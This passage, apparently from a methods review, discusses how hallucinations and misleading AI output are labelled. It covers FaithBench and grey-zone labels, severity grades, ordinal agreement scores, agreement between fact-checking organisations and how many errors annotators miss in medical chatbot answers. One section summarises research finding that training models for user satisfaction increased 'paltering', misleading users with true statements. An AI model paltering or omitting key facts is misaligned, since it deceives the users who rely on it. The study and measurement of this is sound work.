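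The researchers could then see why annotators disagree about a particular text. Suppose 9 of the 27 annotators mark a summary as wrong. If these are the nine who used the strict guideline, everyone understood the summary the same way and the label depended on the guideline. If one person in each of the nine groups of three marked it, changing the guideline and the type of annotator made no difference, and the text itself is more likely to be the cause of the disagreement. If only the crowdworkers marked it, they may have missed the supporting passage in the source, which a reviewer could check.

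The texts should also include some planted errors, because a guideline can raise agreement by excluding difficult cases. If annotators were told to mark only wrong names and numbers, they would probably agree very closely, but they would leave every false explanation unmarked.

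## Whether partly true and misleading claims need more than two labels

Suppose a trial finds that a new drug cut deaths from 2 in 1,000 patients to 1 in 1,000, and a chatbot writes that "the drug halves deaths". The arithmetic is right, but a patient who reads only this sentence may expect a large benefit, when doctors would have to treat 1,000 people to prevent one death. Another chatbot writes that "the drug halves deaths and hospital stays", although hospital stays did not change. Annotators could label the two sentences in several ways:

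| Labelling scheme | "The drug halves deaths" | "The drug halves deaths and hospital stays" |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | True | False |
| Supported, contradicted or unverifiable, given the trial report | Supported | Contradicted |
| Five-point scale from false to true | Anywhere from half true to true | About half true |
| Separate scores for accuracy and misleadingness | Accurate but misleading | Half accurate and misleading |

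The sentence about hospital stays is partly true, and a project can handle it without new labels by splitting it into a true claim and a false one. Splitting does not help with "the drug halves deaths", which contains no false claim but misleads because it leaves out how rare deaths were to begin with. On a truth scale, an annotator who thinks this omission is serious could give the sentence the same grade as the one about hospital stays, and nobody could tell from the grade whether the fault was an omission or a false claim.

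### FaithBench

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) added two labels for borderline cases. They had ten language models summarize short passages and collected 660 of the summaries, choosing passages for which automatic detectors had disagreed about most of the summaries. Eleven annotators, roughly half of them graduate students and the rest machine learning engineers, highlighted suspect spans and labelled each one. Every summary had at least two annotators, and most had three.

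| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Consistent | The passage supports the text |
| Benign | The passage does not support the text, but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, and a reader would accept or welcome it |
| Questionable | Not clearly a hallucination, and people may disagree |
| Unwanted | A clear hallucination that is not benign |

Each annotator's label for a whole summary was the worst label they had given any part of it, in the order shown. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels, 0.68 when benign counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable became a third level. Bao and colleagues conclude that borderline cases are subjective and therefore need their own labels. But vague definitions would also lower agreement, and the researchers list the low agreement on these labels as a limitation and call for a better taxonomy.

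The scores are also not fully independent, because annotators discussed their disagreements after a first round of working alone. Agreement in the first round could be as low as 0. The discussion raised it considerably, although confident annotators could keep their original labels. Bao and colleagues say the first round shows that even experienced people miss hallucinations. If so, much of the early disagreement came from overlooked errors, which adding more label categories would not fix.

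The conference version of *FaithBench*, by Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), has 750 summaries and nearly identical scores, but it describes the 0.68 as agreement on three separate labels: consistent, benign and unwanted. One of the two descriptions is probably wrong, so it is unclear how much merging the benign label helped.

The choice of labels greatly affects the hallucination rates. The table shows four of the ten models in the 2024 version, with their ranks from fewest hallucinations to most:

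| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (joint 7th) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% (9th) | 75% (8th) | 84% (joint 7th) |

Newer models have long superseded all of these, and the rates are high because the items were deliberately hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate is 21 percentage points lower than Qwen2.5-7B's if only unwanted hallucinations count, but the two rates are equal if all three labels count. For 21% of Claude's summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition, compared with 8% of Qwen's. Users who want a strict summary and users who welcome background information could reasonably prefer different columns.

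Small differences in rank mean little. The published percentages are consistent with 61 summaries per model, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only one summary away from third place in the first column. But the larger shift also appears in the 2025 version, where the model falls from joint third to seventh.

### Defining the grey area

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that annotators cannot apply labels like "benign" consistently, because what one reader welcomes another may reject. They define their labels by what supports a sentence *s*. Let *D* be the source document and *E* be knowledge of the world outside it:

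$$\text{Out-Dependent: } D \not\models s \text{ and } D \cup E \models s$$

$$\text{Fabricated: } D \not\models s,\; D \not\models \neg s \text{ and } D \cup E \not\models s$$

A sentence is out-dependent if checking it against the source requires outside knowledge, and fabricated if it lacks support even with that knowledge. In one example, the source says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. Only readers who know that the winner receives a green jacket can see the connection. Another label, Ambiguous, covers sentences with two plausible readings that lead to different labels.

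Of the 2,044 summary sentences in the study, 15% were fabricated or contradicted the source, 9% were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. Uncertainty about what outside knowledge to allow was therefore a much more common problem in these summaries than double meanings. GPT-5 contradicted the source or fabricated something in 6% of its sentences, and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Its error rate could be 6% or 22%, depending on whether sentences in the second group count as errors.

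Ding and colleagues also found labels in FaithBench that they consider wrong. One source says that five holes-in-one on the same day equalled a record, but the summary attributes the record to one golfer's two holes-in-one. Two of the four annotators labelled the sentence questionable and one labelled it benign, although it is a plain error. This example supports the common worry that annotators may use grey labels to avoid working out a difficult case.

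Stricter definitions should help annotators agree, but Ding and colleagues report no agreement score that would show this. The definitions also leave room for argument, because they treat knowledge of language, but not knowledge of the world, as part of every document, and one could argue that "green jacket" is simply golf vocabulary.

Valjakka and colleagues found that automatic labels based on a faithfulness criterion marked 53% of a set of correct answers as hallucinations. When they removed the added true details, the figure fell to 23%. A separate label for true but unsupported details would let readers calculate both rates from the same data.

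### Severity

FaithBench would label both a wrong middle initial and a wrong dose of medicine as unwanted hallucinations. Severity grades separate them, and can change a headline figure as much as the grey labels do. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reported that journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants, on criteria including accuracy, sourcing and context. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. A BBC/EBU document defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. Including minor issues raises the figure to 81%, according to Search Engine Journal. Major accuracy problems affected only 20% of answers.

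Two-label projects also need a threshold, but it appears only in their guidelines. If the journalists had recorded only whether an answer had a significant issue, nobody could have calculated the 81%. Projects can always merge grades later, but they would have to annotate the text again to split a two-way label.

Severity depends on what readers will do with the text, so judging it often takes an expert. For *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), seven annotators with medical degrees or advanced clinical training labelled each error's type and clinical risk separately. A wrong date, for example, could be harmless in a patient's family history but dangerous in a record of when a drug was given.

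It is less clear how many grades are useful. In *HALAS* (2026), a study of text that speech-recognition systems invented, GPT-4o mini graded each hallucination as minor, moderate or severe. Moderate was the rarest grade for every system. Most hallucinations were either harmless filler or changed the meaning, so two grades might have been enough. *HALAS* reports a Fleiss's kappa above 0.79, but this measures agreement among five runs of the same model, not whether people would choose the same grades.

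Finer labels can also save work. Ding and colleagues separated sentences that closely restate the source from those that follow from it less directly. Using web pages, GPT-5 could set aside over 60% of sentences as supported, and fewer than 4% of those contained hallucinations. Reviewers could then focus mostly on the rest.

### Near misses and the case for two labels

Supporters of two labels reply that annotators make simple decisions more consistently. Agreement was almost perfect in *Halluscoring 2026*, but lower with finer categories in *HalluTruthQA-4K* and with a rating scale in FRANK's pilot. Two labels also give a percentage that readers can compare across studies, if the studies use the same rules. With grades, researchers must first decide how much each grade counts.

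In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully (scored 1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). A sentence with nine of its ten details supported therefore got the same score as one with a single supported detail out of ten.

On 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages, the human judge and GPT-4o chose the same grade 56% of the time. The table shows how often each combination occurred, with four of the shares calculated from the published totals:

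| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: none | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Human: partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Human: full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

The judges were one grade apart on 37% of the pairs and two grades apart on only 7%. Ordinary kappa treats both kinds of disagreement alike. An ordinal agreement score counts the near misses as smaller disagreements. One such score is weighted kappa:

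$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k} d_{jk}\,o_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k} d_{jk}\,e_{jk}}$$

Here $o_{jk}$ is the observed share of items to which one judge gives grade *j* and the other gives grade *k*, $e_{jk}$ is the share expected by chance, and $d_{jk}$ is the distance between the two grades. Different distances give different scores for the same labels:

| How distance is measured | One grade apart | Two grades apart | Agreement |
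|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference counts fully | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| In proportion to the gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 |
| By the square of the gap | 0.25 | 1 | 0.51 |

Agreement rises from 0.33 to 0.51 although no judge changed a label. Krippendorff's alpha for ordered labels calculates the distances between grades from how often annotators use each one, so the same two grades can be closer together in one dataset than in another. Researchers who report an ordinal score should therefore say which distance they used and also report ordinary kappa or alpha.

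Giving credit for near misses also assumes that the grades measure one thing. FaithBench ranks "questionable" between "benign" and "unwanted", but an annotator may choose it because they are undecided, not because they think the error is moderately bad. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, avoid this confusion with a scale from −1 for false to 1 for true, where the middle means uncertainty. They score fact-checking systems by squared error, so one completely reversed verdict counts as much as 36 verdicts that are each off by a third of a point. They argue that this reflects the practical consequences of serious mistakes. The right ratio might be higher for a medical chatbot, and a two-label scheme would not need such a ratio.

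Some of the disagreements over partial support were ordinary mistakes. When an independent person rechecked 537 disputed pairs, the new labels matched GPT-4o's about half the time and the original human judge's about a third of the time. Thakur and colleagues found that human judges had sometimes missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. Merging the grades would hide some of these mistakes without correcting them.

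### True but misleading output

None of the faithfulness schemes described above would catch "the drug halves deaths". It would count as consistent in FaithBench and as supported in Ding and colleagues' scheme. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study such statements as "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead. In one of their examples, a chatbot tells a customer that an investment fund has historically had strong returns but leaves out its high risks. They found that training models for users' immediate satisfaction made paltering more frequent and more harmful. A hallucination rate that counts only false claims could therefore improve while paltering gets worse.

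However, people may not be able to label such statements reliably. Ten people judged each of 30 chatbot answers for paltering, and alpha was 0.11. If about half the labels were "yes", two raters would have agreed around 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Liang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of the task.

Some of the disagreement has a simpler explanation. The raters saw only the conversation, although some scenarios gave the chatbot information that the user lacked. A rater who was not told about the fund's risks can only guess that the answer omits them. In a follow-up study, 300 other people saw an LLM judge's verdict and reasons, and 92% of their responses on paltering agreed with the verdict. But Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict probably influenced them. Neither study shows how well people agree when they have the missing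 facts and no suggested answer.

Other researchers give annotators something definite to compare. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a benchmark of news previews that mislead by omission, uses the full article as the reference. In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) records what a reader is likely to conclude from a message and what the evidence warrants. The message is misleading to the extent that the two differ. For the drug, a reader might conclude "this will greatly improve my chances of survival", while the evidence warrants "this prevents one death per 1,000 patients". Yi also labels how the message misleads, for example through omission, exaggeration or an unsupported inference.

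The labelling scheme can determine how common misleading claims appear to be. Yi studied messages that had attracted fact-checkers' attention and found that most of the misleading ones did not involve outright fabrication. Rothermel and colleagues also began with fact-checked claims, but scored truth and missing context separately. Of the 12,453 claims that failed overall, only 192 (1.5%) failed for missing context. However, their procedure stops once a claim proves false or its picture appears out of context, so it never records omissions in those claims.

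The labels for missing context are also hard to assess. Four language models produced them from fact-checkers' articles, and human verdicts matched the labels on 99% of a sample of 116 claims. But about 98% of all the claims scored for context had passed, so a labeller that approved everything would have done almost as well. A better test would use a sample in which half the claims leave out something important.

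### Testing the choice

The existing evidence favours separate, simple questions over one long truth scale. An annotator could first decide whether a claim is accurate, then use the source to decide whether it would mislead a reader. Each question needs only two labels. Annotators could also grade the severity of any fault they find if the project is concerned with harm, and separately mark true claims that are missing from the source if it measures faithfulness.

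Researchers could test whether the extra labels are worthwhile by extending the experiment on guidelines proposed earlier. They would give some annotators two labels and others grades, and plant omissions as well as errors. They would then merge the grades into two labels by a rule fixed in advance and compare the two groups' recall, false alarms and time. If the graders still caught as many planted errors after merging, the only drawback of the added detail would be the extra time. If they labelled many of those errors questionable, as annotators did with the golf record, two labels would be safer.

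Planted omissions show whether annotators notice missing information, but not whether its absence misleads readers. Researchers could test this by telling one group of readers only that the drug halves deaths, giving another group the full figures, and asking both to estimate how many lives the drug saves per 1,000 patients. If the first group typically answered 100 or 500 and the second answered 1, the sentence would have misled its readers, however annotators had labeled it. Repeating this with many sentences would show whether the "misleading" label predicts readers' mistakes and how serious an omission must be to deserve the label.

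## Whether professional fact-checkers reach the same verdicts

Professional fact-checkers have training, time to look for sources, and colleagues who question their conclusions. Few annotation projects can match these conditions. One fact-checker interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) described a peer review system in which the organisation decides verdicts collectively. If careful procedure removes disagreement, two such organisations should nearly always give the same claim the same verdict.

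A published verdict is therefore more like an adjudicated label than one annotator's first judgment. Comparing two organisations shows how often their teams reach the same verdict, but not how much the people within each team disagreed before reaching it.

Many organisations grade claims on a truth scale. The table roughly follows how researchers have matched the scales of three American organisations: PolitiFact, which mainly checks politicians; the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker; and Snopes, which also checks rumours.

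| Grade | PolitiFact | *Washington Post* | Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Geppetto Checkmark | True |
| 2 | Mostly True | One Pinocchio | Mostly True |
| 3 | Half True | Two Pinocchios | Mixture |
| 4 | Mostly False | Three Pinocchios | Mostly False |
| 5 | False, or Pants on Fire if also ridiculous | Four Pinocchios | False |

Snopes also has labels outside the scale, such as "Miscaptioned", "Satire" and "Unproven". Other organisations, including Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy, write their verdicts in one or more sentences, which can explain which part of a claim is wrong.

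### Snopes and PolitiFact

The largest comparison is by Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*. They collected 11,639 fact checks by Snopes and 10,710 by PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022, and used software to pair claims with similar wording. It found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims. The two organisations had given the same rating to 521 of these, or 69.6%. Lee and colleagues then read the other 228 pairs and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

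| Reason | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different rating systems | 98 | Snopes has labels that PolitiFact lacks, such as "Miscaptioned". |
| Different focus | 59 | On a supposed pay rise for Congress, Snopes chose "False" and PolitiFact "Mostly False". |
| Not quite the same claim | 57 | Snopes rated "True" that five people died during the Capitol riot. PolitiFact rated "False" that only one did. |
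| Timing | 13 | Snopes called a rumour about the rapper DMX "Unproven". Three days later, PolitiFact called it "False". |
| Contradiction | 1 | The two organisations read a sentence by the politician Ben Carson differently. |

Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement was high, with one real conflict in 749 pairs. Whether the other 227 differences count as disagreement depends on why the verdicts differ. The verdicts on the riot are consistent with each other, so that pair should not have been in the comparison. "Miscaptioned" and "False" can both be right about a genuine photograph with an invented caption.

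The claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022 is a harder case. Both organisations knew that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact gave the claim some credit because a spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets. The two teams agreed on the facts but disagreed about how false the claim was. Both would have marked it as wrong if the only labels were right and wrong, but in a project that grades errors by severity they would have given it different labels, even if the difference is described as one of "focus".

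The next table shows how the agreement rate rises as researchers accept more of the explanations.

| Treatment of the differences | Same verdict | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the ratings as published | 521 of 749 | 69.6% |
| Drop the 57 pairs with different claims | 521 of 692 | 75.3% |
| Also count different rating systems as agreement | 619 of 692 | 89.5% |
| Also drop the 13 differences in timing | 619 of 679 | 91.2% |
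| Also count differences in focus as agreement | 678 of 679 | 99.9% |

The last step removes nearly all the remaining disagreement and depends on a subtle judgment. Carson had written that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and PolitiFact took it to include any American, so they gave opposite ratings to the claim that Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. One could also call that a difference in focus, and another reader might see some of the 59 as contradictions. Lee and colleagues discussed the pairs until they agreed on the categories, but they report no agreement score from before the discussion.

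The first adjustment is also one-sided. Lee and colleagues looked for false matches among the 228 pairs with different ratings and found 57, a quarter of them, but did not recheck the 521 pairs with the same rating. Two different claims can easily get the same rating by chance, because most published fact checks end in "False" or "Mostly False". In a test on pairs that people had matched by hand, only 75% of the software's matches were correct. If a quarter of the 521 were also false matches, about 391 real agreements would remain out of 562 real matches, and the rate would still be 69.6%. The software also missed 31% of the true matches in the test, and nobody knows how often the organisations agreed on the claims it missed.

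Some matching verdicts may not be independent. PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the earlier one by Snopes, and the American Press Institute describes fact-checkers as willing to cite and link to one another's reporting. The practice is sensible, but a mistake in the first article could spread to the second, and the matching verdicts would then look like confirmation.

### How researchers merge the grades

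Earlier studies reached very different conclusions, largely because they merged the grades differently. Mass communication researcher Michelle Amazeen compared fact checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives the results for FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Post*. They agreed on 95% to 100% of claims, depending on which fact-checkers had checked the claim, which implies about three disagreements in 150.

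Amazeen counted every degree of inaccuracy as the same verdict, so "Mostly True" and "Pants on Fire" would have matched. Amazeen told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that this was because the two scales corresponded poorly, and One Pinocchio did not consistently mean "Mostly True". But fact-checkers mostly write about claims they doubt, so this approach puts nearly every claim in one category. If each organisation found 95% of the claims at least partly inaccurate, verdicts assigned at random at that rate would match 90.5% of the time.

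Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student in political science at Stanford, compared PolitiFact's and the *Post*'s ratings of statements by candidates in the 2016 election. In a 2017 draft, Lim reported that 14 of the 70 statements that both had rated, or 20%, received "completely opposite" ratings. The draft's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and describes this as much lower than social scientists usually accept.

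Poynter objected that no statement had received the top grade from one organisation and either of the bottom two from the other. Lim had put grades 1 to 3 in one group and grades 4 and 5 in another, so "Half True" and Three Pinocchios counted as opposite verdicts even though they are adjacent grades. At least seven of the supposed opposites were adjacent grades like these.

PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, called the matching of the two scales "overly rigid" and argued that Two Pinocchios could mean either "Half True" or "Mostly False". This is a good defence against the charge of contradiction. But if she is right, nobody can translate one scale into the other precisely enough to test agreement on the middle ratings.

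An invented example shows how much the grouping matters. Suppose two organisations rate the same 100 claims and give 70 of them the same grade. Their grades for the other 30 differ by one step: 1 claim is split between "True" and "Mostly True", 6 between "Mostly True" and "Half True", 14 between "Half True" and "Mostly False", and 9 between "Mostly False" and "False".

| How researchers group the grades | Disagreements left | Agreement |
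|---|---|---|
| Five separate grades | 30 | 70% |
| Top two, middle, bottom two (Lee and colleagues) | 20 | 80% |
| Top three, bottom two (Lim's draft) | 14 | 86% |
| "True", everything else (Amazeen) | 1 | 99% |

Lim splits the verdicts into two groups at the point where fact-checkers disagree most, whereas Amazeen splits them where there are hardly any claims. The published version of Lim's study, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), describes the pattern without relying on two groups. The organisations agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less on statements in the "Half True" and "Mostly False" range. Lim suggests that politicians make some statements ambiguous on purpose.

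The same problem affects anyone who trains or tests software on fact-checkers' verdicts. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) sorts 214,646 fact checks in 51 languages into "False", "True" and "Not Clear". It counts "Misleading" as "False" but "Missing Context" and "Half True" as "Not Clear". The sentence "the drug halves deaths" could therefore be classed as "False" or "Not Clear", depending on whether a fact-checker had chosen "Misleading" or its near-synonym "Missing Context". Lim's draft would have grouped "Half True" with the true verdicts, and Amazeen would have grouped it with the false ones.

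### Statements by Donald Trump

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, matched claims more strictly than the software did. They took 513 statements that Trump had made as president and PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse. Two people searched for each one in the *Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading statements, looking for the same phrase, the same topic and a date within three days. They found only 77.4% of the statements, even though the *Post* had tried to check everything Trump said.

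The two organisations' grades had a correlation of 0.45 on the 109 statements that both had graded. Agreement was nearly perfect for "Pants on Fire" and weakest for "Half True", where the number of Pinocchios looked almost random. Most disagreements were by only one grade. One of the larger disagreements was over Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave it Four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because Trump had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

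Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers almost always agree on whether a statement is true or false. Their main comparison could hardly have shown otherwise, because the *Post* had given them only statements with two or more Pinocchios. Any match was therefore bound to be a statement that both organisations had faulted. The 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True" are a better test, and only one of them was in the *Post*'s database. However, the researchers searched by exact wording, so they could have missed a statement that the *Post* had transcribed differently.

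Some disagreement may also be hidden among the PolitiFact statements missing from the *Post*'s data. About 35% of the statements PolitiFact rated "Half True" were missing, compared with about 20% of those it rated worse. These shares would probably be similar if the *Post* had simply overlooked statements. The *Post* may have judged some of the half-truths to be accurate or worth only One Pinocchio, in which case the study recorded differences in verdict as differences in selection.

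The four researchers also checked ten of the statements themselves, without consulting any published fact checks. They all reached the same verdict on eight. On the other two statements, three researchers said "false" and the fourth thought the evidence was too ambiguous to decide. Ten statements is a very small sample, but the result fits the larger comparison, because the researchers disagreed about how much evidence a "false" label needs.

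### Claims that two organisations choose

Agreement figures like these cover only the claims that both organisations chose to check. Only about 6.5% of the claims in Lee and colleagues' study had a match, and about one in ten in Lim's. Markowitz and colleagues looked up 100 of PolitiFact's Trump statements on two other sites and found 8 on Snopes and 21 on FactCheck.org. None of the verdicts conflicted, but a sample of 21 would still show no conflict about one time in twenty if organisations disagreed on 13% of such statements.

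Claims checked by two organisations are probably easier to judge than average. PolitiFact looks for statements that are verifiable, significant and likely to spread. Full Fact's *How we fact check* gives priority to claims with the most potential for harm, which can mean claims that have spread widely. A claim that meets both organisations' criteria is likely to be prominent and to have evidence available. Consistent with this, half-truths were under-represented among the *Post*'s statements that PolitiFact also checked. But several fact-checkers can also choose a prominent political claim because people dispute what it means.

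Claim selection can also hide disagreements. FactCheck.org usually stops work on a claim that appears to be true. If PolitiFact rated the same claim "False", a researcher would find only PolitiFact's published verdict and record that FactCheck.org had not checked the claim.

Researchers can compare fact-checkers on broader topics without needing identical claims. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared what the *Post*, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org had published on climate change, racism and the national debt, and found substantial differences in both the questions the sites asked and the answers they gave. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the sites agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. Two sites can publish different conclusions about the consequences of debt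 because they checked different statements, so this is weaker evidence of conflicting verdicts than a comparison of matched claims. The findings do suggest that fact-checkers agree more on whether something exists than on what it will cause.

The claims that fact-checkers publish on also differ from those in a chatbot's answer. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 39 organisations rated only 8% of 115,952 claims true, while Grok, a chatbot that checks claims at the request of users on the social network X, rated 51.4% true. In OpenAI's chart for o3, more than 87% of claims were correct. Fact-checkers' agreement on false claims therefore gives little idea of how often they would wrongly mark a true claim as false. When most claims in an answer are true, even a low rate of such mistakes could produce as many wrong marks as correct ones.

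### Giving everyone the same claims

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by assigning the same claims to every fact-checker. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had three professional fact-checkers research the same 207 news articles, then compared groups of laypeople with them. These articles were still not typical, because Facebook's algorithms had flagged them for checking.

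*NewsBench* (2026) is closer to hallucination labelling. Domain experts judged claims from AI answers about the news as true or false, and on the test set their alpha was only 0.39. If about 15% of the claims were false, two experts would still have agreed on roughly 84% of all the claims. The reasoning they recorded showed that most of their disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could read the same government statements and still disagree about whether they justify "most".

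Some of the errors were less debatable. A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that an LLM judge had flagged as false but the experts had accepted. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in an identifiable way. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. An expert could have accepted this as close enough or overlooked the word "all", and a reader could not tell which from the label alone.

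There seems to be no published figure for how often fact-checkers in different countries agree on the same claim. *FACTors* (2025) notes that fact-checking organisations are more likely to investigate the same claims as their number grows. Overlap across borders can still be tiny, with fewer than 1% of the claims checked by the Australian Associated Press matching one from Snopes or PolitiFact. Researchers would also have to convert the verdicts into common labels, as *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) did for French and German fact checks with widely varying rating schemes. A low agreement rate between countries could come from that conversion as easily as from disagreement between fact-checkers.

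Fact-checkers have begun to label chatbots' answers themselves. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They annotated the answers to 22 questions by hand, using benchmark answers and five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, but several models described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Graders might disagree about whether such an answer is false or correct but incomplete.

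Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises the same editorial standards as the charity's ordinary fact checks and full publication of the results, but it does not explain how graders settle disagreements. If two people scored each answer separately and Full Fact published both scores alongside the final one, the benchmark would also provide professional verdicts on the same claims, on the same scale, made before any discussion. The comparisons of Snopes, PolitiFact and the *Post* lack such verdicts.

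## How many errors people miss in long answers

Even two professional fact-checkers can overlook the same error, and agreement scores will not show it, so researchers have to measure recall. They either have people recheck labelled text more thoroughly, or plant errors and count how many of them readers find.

### Checking medical answers again

Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers to questions that patients and parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of them, the prompt told the model to insert a factual error. The labelling had three stages:

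1. Twenty first-pass annotators (medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers) rated each answer as a whole, then labelled it section by section. A section is roughly a paragraph or a list item. Most answers had between two and eight annotators.
2. GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, labelled every section that contained a claim and gave a reason for each verdict.
3. Adjudicators reviewed 834 sections, nearly all because the annotators had disagreed with each other or with the judge. Twenty-one general practitioners answered from their own knowledge, and 156 fact-checkers had to look for a source. Both groups saw the comments of the annotators and the judge.

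The first-pass annotators agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.15 for sections. They were unanimous on 1,339 of the 1,741 sections that contained a claim and had several annotators, but they all saw an error in only six of those. The medical adjudicators then found errors in 692 of the 834 sections they reviewed, and the fact-checkers found errors in 596.

To score the first-pass labels, Cecil and Freedman combined the adjudicators' verdicts with the undisputed labels:

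| Whose labels | Adjudicators | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual annotator | Medical experts | 87% | 21% |
| An individual annotator | Fact-checkers | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | Medical experts | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |

When an annotator marked an error, the adjudicators usually agreed, but each annotator missed about four errors in five. Recall ranged from 11% to 37% across the three groups of annotators. Combining all the annotators' marks would still have left out many errors. The judge flagged 389 sections that no annotator had marked, and the medical experts rejected only 62 of all its marks. So at least 327 errors, nearly half of those the experts upheld, were missed by every annotator who saw them.

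In one of these sections, a chatbot tells a parent that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis can cause greasy stools. The judge objected that ulcerative colitis usually does not cause them, because it affects only the colon. The medical adjudicator had seen no error either, but after reading the comment wrote, "I was initially wrong". Many of the missed errors were more obvious to the experts. In 35% of their judgments, they saw an error serious enough to hinder the patient's actions or understanding before reading any comments.

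Annotators' overall impressions were a poor guide to the number of errors in an answer. The correlation between an answer's average accuracy rating and its share of faulty sections was only −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation. Most of the longer answers with the highest possible rating had at least one faulty section, and in several of them, more than half the sections were faulty.

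The missing labels also made the judge, GPT-5, look useless. Its precision was 2% when it was scored only on sections where the first-pass annotators all agreed, because nearly every error it found was counted as a false alarm.

### How reliable the 21% is

The adjudicators were not very consistent. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05. Since nearly 90% of their labels were "error", random labels in those proportions would have matched about 80% of the time. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of sections, for an alpha of about 0.15. The two groups also disagreed with each other. When one answer said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue, a fact-checker found no source for this and called it a fabrication, while a medical expert considered it a possible complication.

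The comments may also have swayed the adjudicators. In about 20% of their judgments, the medical experts decided that a section was wrong only after reading what an annotator or the judge had written about it. If we exclude those errors and assume that the annotators had found none of them, individual recall rises from 21% to about 27%.

Cecil and Freedman's most important caveat is that the judge helped build the reference they used to score it. In nine new runs with the same prompt, GPT-5's median recall against the medical experts' labels was 67% instead of 71%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that had proposed no candidates, reached 59%.

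This circularity favours the judge, but it cannot explain the annotators' low recall, because adding more real errors to the reference could only lower their recall. The measured recall would be too low only if the adjudicators had upheld errors that were not there. For the true recall to be 50%, about 58% of the errors the medical experts upheld would have to be false, and all of those would have to be in sections the annotators had left unmarked. That seems unlikely, since both groups of adjudicators found an error in about two thirds of the sections.

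The first-pass instructions said that annotators did not need to verify references, but adjudicators could count a false citation as an error, so the adjudicators may have used a broader definition of error. The instruction probably explains little of the gap, though, because the annotators evidently did look at references. Adjudicators classed 21% to 29% of the annotators' comments as being about citations, compared with 16% of the judge's.

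The adjudicators never reviewed a random sample of undisputed sections, so nobody knows how well they would agree on ordinary text or how many errors are still unmarked. Cecil and Freedman also cannot tell slips, such as clicking the wrong button, from considered disagreement. They point out that, on the strictest reading, their results apply only to their own data.

### Missing errors in other datasets

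To see whether the problem was peculiar to their data, Cecil and Freedman ran the same judge on MedExpert, a published set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Medical experts then reviewed 124 sections on which the judge and the published labels disagreed:

| Dispute | Sections | Experts found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge had marked an error | 65 | 51 (78%) |
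| Only the published labels had an error | 59 | 32 (54%) |

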